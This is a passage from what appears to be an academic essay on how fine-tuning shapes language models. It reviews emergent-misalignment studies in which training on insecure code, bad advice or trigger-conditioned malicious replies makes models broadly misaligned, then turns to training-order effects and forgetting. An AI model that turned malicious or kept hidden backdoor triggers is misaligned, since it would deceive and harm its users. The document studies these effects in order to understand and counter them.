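The account also predicts that the kind of bad answer matters, and several results support this. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice that was either obviously or subtly wrong. The obviously wrong advice, much of it cartoonish, led to more satirical and absurd answers, as we would expect if it suggested that the model was a joker. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,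 found that training on human-written web documents about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on pairs of instructions and replies made from the same content did. This fits the account, because a story about a villain is only weak evidence about the assistant's character, while a villainous reply is direct evidence. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that openly evil replies caused far more misalignment than incorrect advice, which had almost no effect on the two models they tested.

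Other results fit this account less easily. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, had several kinds of bad advice rated for how openly harmful they were. Extreme-sports advice scored highest, but training on it produced misaligned answers only 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for medical advice. Perhaps dangerous sports tips suggest a reckless author rather than a hostile one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems makes models more inclined to evil, although bad mathematics would ordinarily suggest incompetence. A defender of the account could reply that an error looks deliberate when the model knows the right answer. Because such replies are available, changing the kind of data alone can't strictly test the account.

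### Mixtures of good and bad answers

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a training set fixed at 6,000 examples. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and the other mixed correct with subtly incorrect health advice. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent incorrect advice in the health series, but only at 75 per cent insecure code in the code series.

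A proportional response would have produced some misalignment at every share, so these curves look more like thresholds. Their order also agrees with the two-author calculation. But Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of code to how they generated the data and to the models' tendency to reply in code, which their grader does not count as misaligned.

The threshold may come from how misalignment was measured. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into interpretable features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in pre-training text. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers. The feature was already substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the training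 data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

A steady shift in log-odds could produce this pattern. Moving the log-odds of a misaligned answer from −9 to −7 raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.09 per cent, which a test of this size would probably miss. The same shift from −3 to −1 raises it from 5 to 27 per cent. As with mixtures of facts, an abrupt start therefore does not prove that the model follows the majority.

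Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with a different kind of good data, ordinary helpful chat. They asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the coding examples. In a second experiment, they trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The cue was a maritime setting, such as feeling bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers for GPT-4o.

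| Bad data and its share of the training set | Standard questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes, 20% | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

With the coding cue, the rate hardly changed as the share of insecure code rose from 20 to 90 per cent. This makes sense if the rate depends on the share of bad answers among similar examples. Every coding example in these mixtures was bad, just as in poisoning research every example containing the attacker's phrase was a planted document. The chat did not conflict with what the code suggested about its writer, so a reasoner could coherently conclude that the assistant is careful in conversation and malicious when coding. Wang and colleagues' mixtures are a better test of conflict, because they included both secure and insecure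 code written for the same kind of request.

Su and colleagues found that a trigger in the prompt was enough to separate the two kinds of example. They trained models on 500 malicious replies to prompts that contained a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 good replies to the same prompts without it. The malicious character then appeared when the trigger was present and otherwise stayed near its original level. By contrast, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat to training data of harmful financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. Requests for advice resemble other chat, which may have made it harder for training to limit the bad behaviour to those requests.

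One result from Dubiński and colleagues is hard to explain with any simple posterior. On some questions, including one that offers the model a wish, cued misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose, and the drop was too consistent across training runs to be chance. More insecure code should not make a malicious author less probable, although it could change which malicious character fits best.

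### Reversal by retraining on good answers

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on good answers. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples in total, secure code had reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, which was one ambiguous answer. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

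The 140 good examples would barely have moved a posterior built on the earlier 6,000 bad ones. If good and bad examples carry equal weight, the single-value reading still favours the malicious author by 5,860 examples. On the mixture reading, the expected share of good answers rises only to 2.3 per cent. Each good example would have to count about 43 times as much as a bad one for the two sets to cancel.

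A defender could argue that the insecure examples were largely redundant. If every pair of examples has the same correlation ρ, a standard approximation treats n examples as equivalent to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, the 6,000 bad examples are worth about 10 independent ones and the 140 good examples are worth 9.4. The two sets would then nearly cancel, and the prior in favour of a helpful assistant would decide the matter.

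The mixing experiment counts against this defence. A mixture of 4,500 insecure code examples and 1,500 secure ones still produced mild misalignment. The retrained model had seen more bad examples and far fewer good ones, yet it gave almost no misaligned answers. If good answers are evidence for a good author, Bayesian updating should make the retrained model the more misaligned of the two, unless the reasoner thinks the author changed partway through. These were separate experiments, and their training settings may have differed, but the difference in the evidence is large.

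Such reversals may look faster than they are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, largely because of differences in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly. Nadaf points out that the mismatch was in safe answers generated for these experiments, so it does not necessarily affect earlier results.

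The reversal was also incomplete. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues still found that 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned with the coding cue after 10,000 good examples.

Counting good and bad texts may be the wrong way to measure the evidence. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment fell to near zero when misaligned models were retrained on 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned them, this time with an aligned model as the teacher. The direction of the change depended on the teacher rather than on the content of the examples.

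### The same bad data spread over more domains

If examples from one domain are redundant, a fixed number of bad examples should provide more evidence when they come from several domains. In the approximation above, 6,000 examples from one domain provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. If 1,500 come from each of four unrelated domains, they provide about as much as 40.

Bad advice in several domains also makes innocent explanations less probable. Suppose that one author in a hundred is ignorant of medicine, one in a hundred is ignorant of finance, and so on, and that one in ten thousand is malicious. After bad medical advice alone, ignorance is a hundred times as probable as malice. After bad advice in four domains, malice is ten thousand times as probable as four independent kinds of ignorance, which have a combined probability of one in a hundred million.

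Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B with a fixed 230,447 tokens of bad data from up to four domains: code, medicine, finance and extreme sports. The main measure was how much training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, in nats (natural-log units). The four-domain mixture raised it by 128.2 nats, a harmless mixture of the same size and variety by 115.2, and the summed weight changes from four separately trained models by 115.6. Training on all four bad domains together therefore raised the log-probability by about 13 nats more than either comparison, with 95 per cent intervals of roughly 9 to 16 and 9 to 17.

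Four domains raised the measure more than one did, which is consistent with the independence argument, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. Judging from the benchmark Nadaf set for the effect, a single domain raised the measure by about 118 nats, so the rise with four domains was only about 8 per cent larger. Most of the four-domain rise also occurs with harmless data. To find out whether variety multiplied the part due to bad advice, we would also need to subtract a harmless single-domain result, but Nadaf had a harmless comparison only for the four-domain mixture.

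Other measures give weaker support. When Nadaf measured misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, the four-domain mixture scored 9.2 nats below the combined weight changes, but 6.3 above the harmless mixture. A judge model rated 26.9 per cent of the four-domain model's answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for single domains, but the difference could be due to chance. Code and finance together reached 41.0 per cent. The evidence that spreading bad data across domains increases misalignment comes from one model and depends on which measure we trust.

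Even a reliable increase would not show that the model had weighed the independence of its evidence. Nadaf contrasts inference with an "accumulation" account, in which broad misalignment is a by-product of weight changes that serve the narrow task. On Nadaf's reading, accumulation predicts no gain from variety, because adding the separate weight changes together had less effect than the sum of their individual effects. But training on all the domains together differs from adding weight changes learned separately. In joint training, a change that makes all bad advice more probable lowers the loss on every batch, while a change that helps with only one domain lowers it on a quarter of them. Gradient descent would therefore favour the shared change without estimating whether the domains were independent.

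### Amplification, erosion and collapse

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as amplification. Pre-training gives the model features for many characters, and training on bad answers strengthens a misaligned character's feature because that feature makes those answers more probable. This is close to persona inference, in which a persona has a high likelihood if it makes the training data more probable. Like the steering vectors discussed earlier, the strengthened feature could be the mechanism behind a shift in belief. But amplification doesn't specify how much each example counts, so it is compatible with a reversal after 140 examples, which is hard to explain as Bayesian updating.

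It also explains why researchers can control misalignment through a few directions in the activations. When Nadaf removed such directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the same directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Removing them also kept the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character.

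According to the erosion account, fine-tuning undoes alignment training and returns the model towards its earlier state. Drake and Eberstadt compared this with amplification in Qwen2.5-32B by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the activations back towards the model before alignment training, and how far it moved them towards a misaligned persona. Secure and insecure code caused almost the same backward movement, so erosion can't explain why only insecure code caused broad misalignment. Movement towards the persona appeared only after low-rank (LoRA) training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o with no safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, which is further evidence against erosion. Erosion remains a plausible explanation for damage that harmless fine-tuning also causes.

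In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the extremes of the scale 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. Repeated answers by the same character also became less stable. Across four model families, the paper's measure of stability fell by 75 per cent on average. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions, though the effect was small outside the last layers.

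Training on secure code also reduced stability by 60 per cent and raised GPT-4o's extreme answers to 48 per cent, so much of this damage was not specific to harmful data. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models' scores for care and fairness dropped, but most models trained on insecure code still scored highly on both without role-play. Collapse explains this difference, while a simple change of character does not. However, the models with triggers could keep a good character and a bad one separate, which would be difficult if the ability to represent characters had broken down completely. Costa and Vicente say that collapse and a shift towards darker characters can occur together.

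### Evidence against persona inference

A posterior depends on the prior and the evidence, so if fine-tuning worked like Bayesian updating, the number of weights trained would not affect the result. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with both low-rank training and training of all the weights. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time after low-rank training and 0.3 per cent of the time after training all the weights. In a separate series, the rate fell from 10.4 to 1.3 per cent as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64, even though the models wrote insecure code more often at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it relies on an existing persona. Training all the weights on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, in about 22 per cent of answers,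 so the method matters more for some data than for others.

A defender of the inference account could say that flexible training makes available a narrower hypothesis, that the assistant writes insecure code but is otherwise well-meaning. That would fit the results, but, as with the warned documents, the prior would then be about which weights training can easily reach rather than about authors.

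Another rival explanation is that the model generalises from its training data to similar prompts. According to Costa and Vicente's summary, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a prompt's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful responses afterwards. The relationship between distance and harmful responses was different when a model was instructed to play an evil persona, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning causes a general switch to an evil character.

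Dubiński and colleagues found a case in which the form of a cue mattered more than its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, and with it they nearly always did. A prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to give the name at substantial rates, although understanding that instruction should have made them less likely to play Hitler. These rates varied widely between training runs.

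## When the order of evidence should matter, and why gradient descent makes it matter

In the retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues, 140 good answers at the end of training undid the effect of 6,000 bad ones. Giving the later answers that much weight is hard to justify if one unchanging author wrote them all, but reasonable if the author may have changed partway. So whether an order effect counts against the Bayesian reading depends on what we assume about the source. Gradient descent also produces order effects regardless of the source.

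### The argument for order invariance

Order invariance is the property that the same evidence leads to the same final belief in whatever order it arrives. The usual argument that a coherent reasoner must have this property rests on three premises:

1. The hidden variable has one value, which stays the same while the evidence arrives.
2. Given that value, the items are independent, and an item's probability does not depend on its position in the sequence.
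3. The reasoner learns each item with certainty and updates by Bayes' rule.

The posterior odds are then the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio per item, and the product is the same in any order. If items are right 80 per cent of the time, seven Paris items and three London items move even odds to 256 to 1 in favour of Paris in all 120 possible orders. The odds along the way can still differ. If the London items come first, the odds fall to 1 to 64 before they rise, and if they come last, the odds reach 16,384 to 1 before they fall.

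Independence is more than the argument needs. A sequence is exchangeable for a reasoner who gives every reordering of it the same probability:

P(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) = P(d_π(1), d_π(2), …, d_π(n)) for every permutation π

On the mixture reading, the items are not independent, because each Paris item makes another one more probable, but they are still exchangeable. With a uniform prior, the sequence Paris, Paris, London has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and London, Paris, Paris has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no items behaves like independent draws with one fixed but unknown proportion. Treating evidence as exchangeable is therefore very close to assuming a fixed hidden variable.

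A reasoner learning which city a code stands for can ignore the order of the items if they are exchangeable given each candidate city, meaning that every order is equally probable. This condition fails when later items respond to earlier ones. In a forum thread where the last post usually corrects the others, "London, then Paris" supports Paris, and the reverse order supports London.

Even then, the order in which someone reads the posts need not matter. If each post has a time stamp, a person who reads the thread backwards ends up with the same information as one who reads it forwards, and so should assign the same probability to Paris. A coherent reasoner can take account of the order in which things happened without being affected by the order in which it learned of them.

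### Variables that change over time

Suppose the GPS company sometimes reassigns its codes, with a 10 per cent chance before each new item that City 50337 has switched between Paris and London. Items are again right 80 per cent of the time. After three Paris items followed by three London items, a reasoner who assumes the city is fixed gives each city a 50 per cent probability. A reasoner who allows for reassignment gives a 90 per cent probability that the code now stands for London, or for Paris if the order is reversed. This second reasoner still uses the early items. When the Paris items come first, it also gives a 90 per cent probability that the code stood for Paris when the first item appeared.

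Engineers track quantities that move by small random amounts with a method called the Kalman filter. After a while, the filter corrects its estimate by the same fraction K of each new error, where

K² / (1 − K) = variance of the movement per step / variance of the noise

A fraction of 0.1 is right if the typical movement per step is about a tenth of the typical noise. Each correction then shrinks the influence of all earlier evidence by 10 per cent, so evidence seen late has more influence. For this source, that recency effect is the coherent response.

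A defender of the Bayesian reading could describe many recency effects in this way, as beliefs about something that changes over time. This works only if the variable could plausibly change that often. A company might reassign a code, but no sensible prior expects France's capital to change every few hundred training examples. The defence also requires training order to reflect chronological order. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an item's position gives no information about its date, and many documents include their dates. A reasoner who reads those dates should reach the same view of the present whether the oldest document comes first or last in training.

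### Evidence that never becomes certain

The premise that the reasoner learns each item with certainty can also fail. A glimpse of a label in poor light might raise the probability that it reads "Paris" to 80 per cent and no further. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. The experience sets new probabilities for a list of alternatives E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. The reasoner keeps all the probabilities that are conditional on each alternative, and gives any other claim A the probability

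q(A) = Σᵢ eᵢ p(A | Eᵢ)

where p is the old probability and eᵢ is the new probability of Eᵢ. This rule need not commute. If one glimpse sets the probability of Paris at 0.8 and another sets it at 0.3, the reasoner ends with whichever number came last.

Order can matter even when the two experiences concern different questions. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, works through an example of Jeffrey's with four possibilities. To fit it to the city code, suppose that the code stands for an office that is either a headquarters or a branch, with these starting probabilities:

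| | Headquarters | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| London | 0.4 | 0.3 |

One experience makes the two cities equally probable, and another makes headquarters and branch equally probable. If the city experience comes first, the reasoner ends with a probability of 0.489 for Paris and 0.5 for headquarters. If it comes second, the values are 0.5 for Paris and 0.452 for headquarters.

Rudolf Carnap explained this in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, as Wagner recounts. The new probabilities reflect all the evidence so far, so the same probabilities can result from different new evidence. In the example, headquarters and branch start out equally probable, so an experience that sets them at 50:50 teaches the reasoner nothing if it comes first. If it comes after the experience about the city, which lowers the probability of headquarters to 0.452, it must support headquarters enough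 to bring that probability back to 0.5.

Hartry Field showed in 1978 how to separate what a new experience contributes from the old evidence. His method describes an experience by its Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds between the alternatives. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so revisions described this way commute. The experience about the office has a factor of 23/19 when it comes second, but a factor of 1 when it comes first. If its factor were 23/19 both times, both orders would give the same result. Starting from even odds, a glimpse with a factor of 4 and another with a factor of 3/7 lead to odds of 12 to 7 for Paris in either order.

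Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that if the same stimulus always had the same factor, looking at it repeatedly would drive the probability towards 1. Fine-tuning for several epochs can cause the same overcounting. In *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but drops the assumption that a physical stimulus determines the factor. He represents identical learning by identical Bayes factors, and the revisions then give the same result in either order. On this view, a model need not learn as much from a second look at the same label as from the first.

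Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defended Jeffrey's rule without changing its inputs. He argued that reversing the order of the new probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them, because an experience that raises the probability of Paris from 0.5 to 0.8 differs from one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.8. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that this fails as a general defence. If we want information to have the same effect in any order, Lange's argument implies that Jeffrey's inputs are the wrong kind. The rule is then defective either because it does not commute its inputs or because it commutes the wrong ones.

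Gradient descent resembles Jeffrey's original inputs more than Field's factors. Training on a dataset in which 80 per cent of the answers are Paris moves the model's probability of answering Paris towards 0.8, whatever it was before, and training next on one with 30 per cent moves it towards 0.3. The debate about Jeffrey conditioning does not justify the resulting recency effect, because a training item, unlike a glimpse in poor light, leaves no doubt that it reads "Paris". Any doubt about whether the item is true belongs in the likelihood, as the reliability r, and evidence handled that way commutes.

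A recency effect therefore shows that updating is incoherent only under a stated model of the source. Late evidence should count no more than early evidence if the variable is fixed, the items are exchangeable given each of its values, and the text itself is not in doubt. If researchers leave any of these conditions open, a coherent reasoner could have produced the same effect.

### A running average under different learning rates

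Gradient descent can favour late evidence even when all three conditions hold. A model with a single adjustable number is enough to show this. Let m be the model's estimate of the share of Paris items, let y be 1 for a Paris item and 0 for a London item, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(y − m)². A gradient step with learning rate η is then

m ← m + η(y − m)

If m starts at 0.5 and η = 0.1, twenty ones raise m to 0.939, and twenty zeros then lower it to 0.114. In the reverse order, m ends at 0.886. A reasoner who treated these 40 items as exchangeable would finish at 0.5 in either order.

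Each step multiplies the influence of every earlier item by 0.9. By the end, the last item accounts for 10 per cent of the estimate, the last ten together for 65 per cent, and the first for 0.16 per cent. More epochs don't correct this imbalance if the order stays the same. If the same sequence of twenty ones and twenty zeros is repeated many times, m settles at 0.108 at the end of each pass.

If the step size is instead 1/(t + 2), where t counts the items from 1, twenty ones raise m to 21/22, and twenty zeros then lower it to 21/42, or 0.5. The reverse order also ends at 0.5. At every stage, m equals (n_A + 1)/(n + 2), the exact Bayesian mean given earlier for the mixture reading, so this version of gradient descent is a Bayesian calculation.

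The reason is that the steps shrink at exactly the right rate. Item t contributes to the final estimate with the weight

w_t = η_t (1 − η_(t+1)) (1 − η_(t+2)) … (1 − η_n)

Two neighbouring items have equal weights when 1/η grows by 1 from one step to the next. The later item counts for more if 1/η grows more slowly than that, and the earlier item counts for more if it grows faster, which is a primacy effect. The table compares four schedules for the same 40 items.

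| Step size | Ones first, then zeros | Zeros first, then ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.114 | 0.886 |
| 1/(t + 2) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Starts at 0.1, falls in a straight line towards zero | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| Starts at 0.1, shrinks by a tenth after every item | 0.717 | 0.283 |

Developers often fine-tune with a learning rate that falls linearly. In this example, that schedule nearly removes the difference between the two orders, but only because the two halves of the data happen to have about the same total effect. The items in the middle count the most, about 12 times as much as the last item and more than twice as much as the first. An experimenter who compared the two halves would therefore see almost no order effect, even though moving a few contrary items from the middle to the end would produce a large one.

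The learning-rate schedule can therefore create recency or primacy on its own, so it is a confound in any experiment on order. Many schedules also include a warm-up, in which the rate rises from near zero over the first steps, further reducing the influence of the earliest items. Developers choose schedules to make training fast and stable, and apply the same one to facts that change and facts that don't, although each schedule could be reinterpreted as a belief about the source. For instance, a constant rate of 0.1 is what a Kalman filter would use for a certain speed of drift.

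### Deriving the order difference for two datasets

The same kind of effect arises in a network with billions of weights. Take two datasets, A and B, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of their losses at the starting weights θ₀. Let H_A and H_B be the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. One step on A leads to

θ_A = θ₀ − η g_A

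The gradient for B at this new point is no longer g_B. To first order it is g_B − η H_B g_A, so a step on B from there leads to

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

Training on B first swaps the letters:

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

The terms in η are the same in both orders and cancel when we subtract, which leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

where O(η³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η³. The running average provides a quick check. Let A be a single one and B a single zero, starting from m = 0.5. The gradients are −0.5 and 0.5 and both Hessians are 1, so with η = 0.1 the formula gives a difference of −0.01. The actual results are 0.495 and 0.505.

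The expression in brackets is a Lie bracket, which mathematicians use to measure how far two movements fail to commute. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, used it to study how the order of training domains affects a model's loss. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) uses it to predict which of two orders will give a lower loss on a third, target dataset. If g_E is the gradient of the target loss, the difference in that loss between the two orders is approximately

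L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

A negative value favours training on A first. The prediction can be zero even when the weights differ, because the difference may lie in a direction that doesn't affect the target. Equal answers after both orders therefore don't prove that the weights are the same. The derivation also needs smooth losses. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) assumes that the losses have three continuous derivatives near the starting point and that the third is bounded.

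### When the order difference vanishes

The term H_B g_A is the change that training on A causes in the gradient for B, and H_A g_B is the change that training on B causes in the gradient for A. The order difference is zero, to second order, when these two changes are equal. Both changes are zero if the datasets depend on entirely separate weights, because training on one then doesn't change the gradient for the other. They are also zero if the model already fits both datasets and both gradients are zero.

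If both losses are linear in the weights, the Hessians are zero and each dataset shifts the weights by a fixed amount regardless of what came before. The sum of log-likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule has this property, but cross-entropy does not. When training adjusts only the log-odds of Paris, swapping the order of one Paris item and one London item changes the final log-odds by about η²p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of Paris. This difference is largest at even odds and shrinks as the model approaches certainty.

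The order difference also depends on how much the datasets conflict. If a model has only one parameter and the two losses have the same constant curvature, the difference is proportional to the distance between the values that A and B favour, so datasets that agree produce no difference. In a larger network, datasets that agree can still produce an order difference, because the two losses can curve by different amounts in different directions even if the same weights minimise both.

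When A and B conflict, training order tends to favour whichever comes last. If their gradients point in exactly opposite directions and both losses curve upwards along that line, the formula gives a higher loss on A when A comes first. This recency effect can arise without the model having any belief about whether the hidden variable has changed.

### How small differences accumulate

At a learning rate of 0.0001, η² is one hundred-millionth, so the order of one step on A and one step on B makes a negligible difference. But if training takes k steps on A and then k steps on B, there are k² such pairs, and their differences add up to roughly (ηk)² times the bracket as long as ηk is small.

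In the running average, the gap between the two final estimates is exactly (1 − (1 − η)ᵏ)², where k is the number of items on each side. The gap is 0.772 with η = 0.1 and k = 20, and 0.750 with η = 0.01 and k = 200. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of ten therefore barely shrinks the gap if the dataset is ten times as large.

Language models are also usually trained with AdamW rather than the plain gradient step. AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the size and direction of each step. With common settings, the gradient average moves a tenth of the way toward each new gradient, so it gives more weight to recent batches. Sweeney reports that these averages make the effect of reordering the data proportional to the learning rate η instead of η², because they change at every step however small η is. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the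 leading term of the effect is then multiplied by one ten-thousandth instead of one hundred-millionth.

Shuffling reduces these effects but does not remove them. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, explains why with the same interaction between gradients and Hessians. The sum of the order effects from successive steps grows in proportion to the number of steps if they point in a consistent direction, but only with its square root if they point in random directions. Over the roughly 790 steps of the city experiment, consistent effects would add up to about 28 times as much as random ones. A shuffled run still has an order, so in the running average with η = 0.1, an endless random sequence with equal numbers of ones and zeros keeps the estimate moving around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

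LeDoux also trained networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 9,973, using 0.3 per cent of the possible problems. Two runs that repeated the same order every epoch, one of them using a random order, reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on test problems within 659 epochs. A run that reshuffled the same examples every epoch reached 0.30 per cent after 5,000 epochs, and an order designed to interfere with learning prevented learning altogether. A reasoner who considered the examples exchangeable would have learned the same thing from all four runs. The gap is extraordinary and comes from one independent researcher's work on an artificial task, so it is weak evidence of the size of order effects in fine-tuned language models. But it suggests that the order of training examples can determine whether a network learns a rule at all, as well as which of two conflicting answers it favours.

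## Forgetting evidence versus revising a belief

Suppose a model identifies City 50337 as Paris after one stage of fine-tuning and as London after a second. If the second stage contained distances that fit London, the model may have revised its answer in response to that evidence. If the second stage contained only chat or mathematics problems, the model forgot its earlier answer because of unrelated training. We can't tell which happened by asking for the city only once, at the end.

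Under coherent Bayesian updating, contrary evidence can revise a belief, but uninformative data can't make the learner forget earlier evidence. If an item is equally probable whether the code stands for Paris or London, its log-likelihood ratio is 0, so a million such items leave the log-odds unchanged.

A reasoner can coherently lose confidence in an answer after seeing unrelated data in two cases. First, distances for other codes can show that the company's records contain many mistakes, which is a good reason to trust the Paris items less. Second, a reasoner who expects the company to reassign its codes becomes less confident as time passes. With the 10 per cent chance of reassignment per item used earlier, a 90 per cent probability of Paris falls to 54 per cent after ten items about something else. If the variable is fixed and the source's reliability is not in question, losing the answer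 after unrelated data is incoherent.

### The unrelated-data control

The basic control uses two copies of the model after the first stage. One trains on contrary items and the other on the same number of unrelated items, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. Suppose that after the first stage the model gives Paris a probability of 95 per cent against London, and that this falls to 20 per cent after the contrary items and 60 per cent after the unrelated ones. In log-odds, Paris falls from 2.94 to −1.39 in the first copy and to 0.41 in the second. The second copy's fall of 2.54 happened without any evidence for London. If the effects of forgetting and revision add up, only the remaining 1.79 of the first copy's 4.33 fall can count as revision.

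Forgetting may not show in a model's answers at first. If unrelated training lowers the log-odds of Paris from 9 to 5, the model still gives Paris a probability above 99 per cent. But at r = 0.8, four contrary items would now overturn the belief, where seven were needed before. Because a belief can lose evidence weight while its content hardly changes, researchers should also test how many contrary items it takes to overturn the belief in the control copy.

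The effect of one step on new data B on the loss for old data A explains why unrelated training does any harm. In the notation used earlier,

L_A(θ − ηg_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η g_A · g_B + ½η² g_B · H_A g_B

*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) explains forgetting with the first term, which raises the old loss when the two gradients point in opposing directions. Once the model has fitted the old data, g_A is close to zero and the second term matters more. Near a minimum that term is never negative, so a small step on new data either raises the old loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the new data are about.

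Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on sets of 2,000 facts until the models recalled all of them, then trained on a second dataset. The table gives the percentage of the original facts that the models still recalled.

| Facts learned first | After other facts (LAMA) | After mathematics (GSM8K) | After mathematics (MATH) | After chat (UltraChat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings paired together | 2.1 | 24.4 | 27.3 | 66.6 |
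| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 7.7 | 19.0 | 92.4 | 48.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.3 | 9.4 | 87.6 | 67.6 |

Neither mathematics dataset is evidence about the trivia, yet the models retained 9.4 per cent of it after one and 87.6 per cent after the other. Some of this difference may come from the length of the second stage, which could vary because training ran until the model had learned the new dataset. The choice of control data clearly matters a lot. In another condition, Chen and colleagues mixed random word sequences into the first stage and general text into the second. Average recall of the random strings after training on other facts rose from 13.5 to 53.2 per cent. Random words carry no information about the strings, so this improvement has no Bayesian explanation.

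Contradictory training can also damage knowledge that it doesn't contradict. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports that contradictory updates to 10 to 100 facts pushed accuracy on unrelated knowledge below 60 per cent, while updates without contradictions did little harm. A researcher who used ordinary chat as the control data might therefore mistake this damage for revision. A better control would contradict another fact the model knows, such as the location of a different city.

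The wording of the later data matters too. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 facts after learning the last one. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 per cent correctly.

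O'Neill and colleagues then separately varied the wording of one early fact and of the ten facts that followed it. Varying the wording of the later facts raised retention of the early fact by 37.6 percentage points, while varying the wording of the early fact itself lowered it by 2.4 points, which could be chance. A coherent reasoner would not drop a fact because of how someone phrased ten others. Repeating one sentence moves the weights further than varied examples do, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may be part of the explanation.

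### How long fabricated facts last

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, followed individual facts through thousands of steps of unrelated training. They wrote five short passages that conflict with common knowledge, including one claiming that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. Each had a scrambled counterpart and a mundane one that used the same keywords sensibly. The researchers inserted the passages while fine-tuning Google's PaLM-8B on ordinary instructions and replies. They then continued fine-tuning without the passages and tracked how well the model still predicted the keywords.

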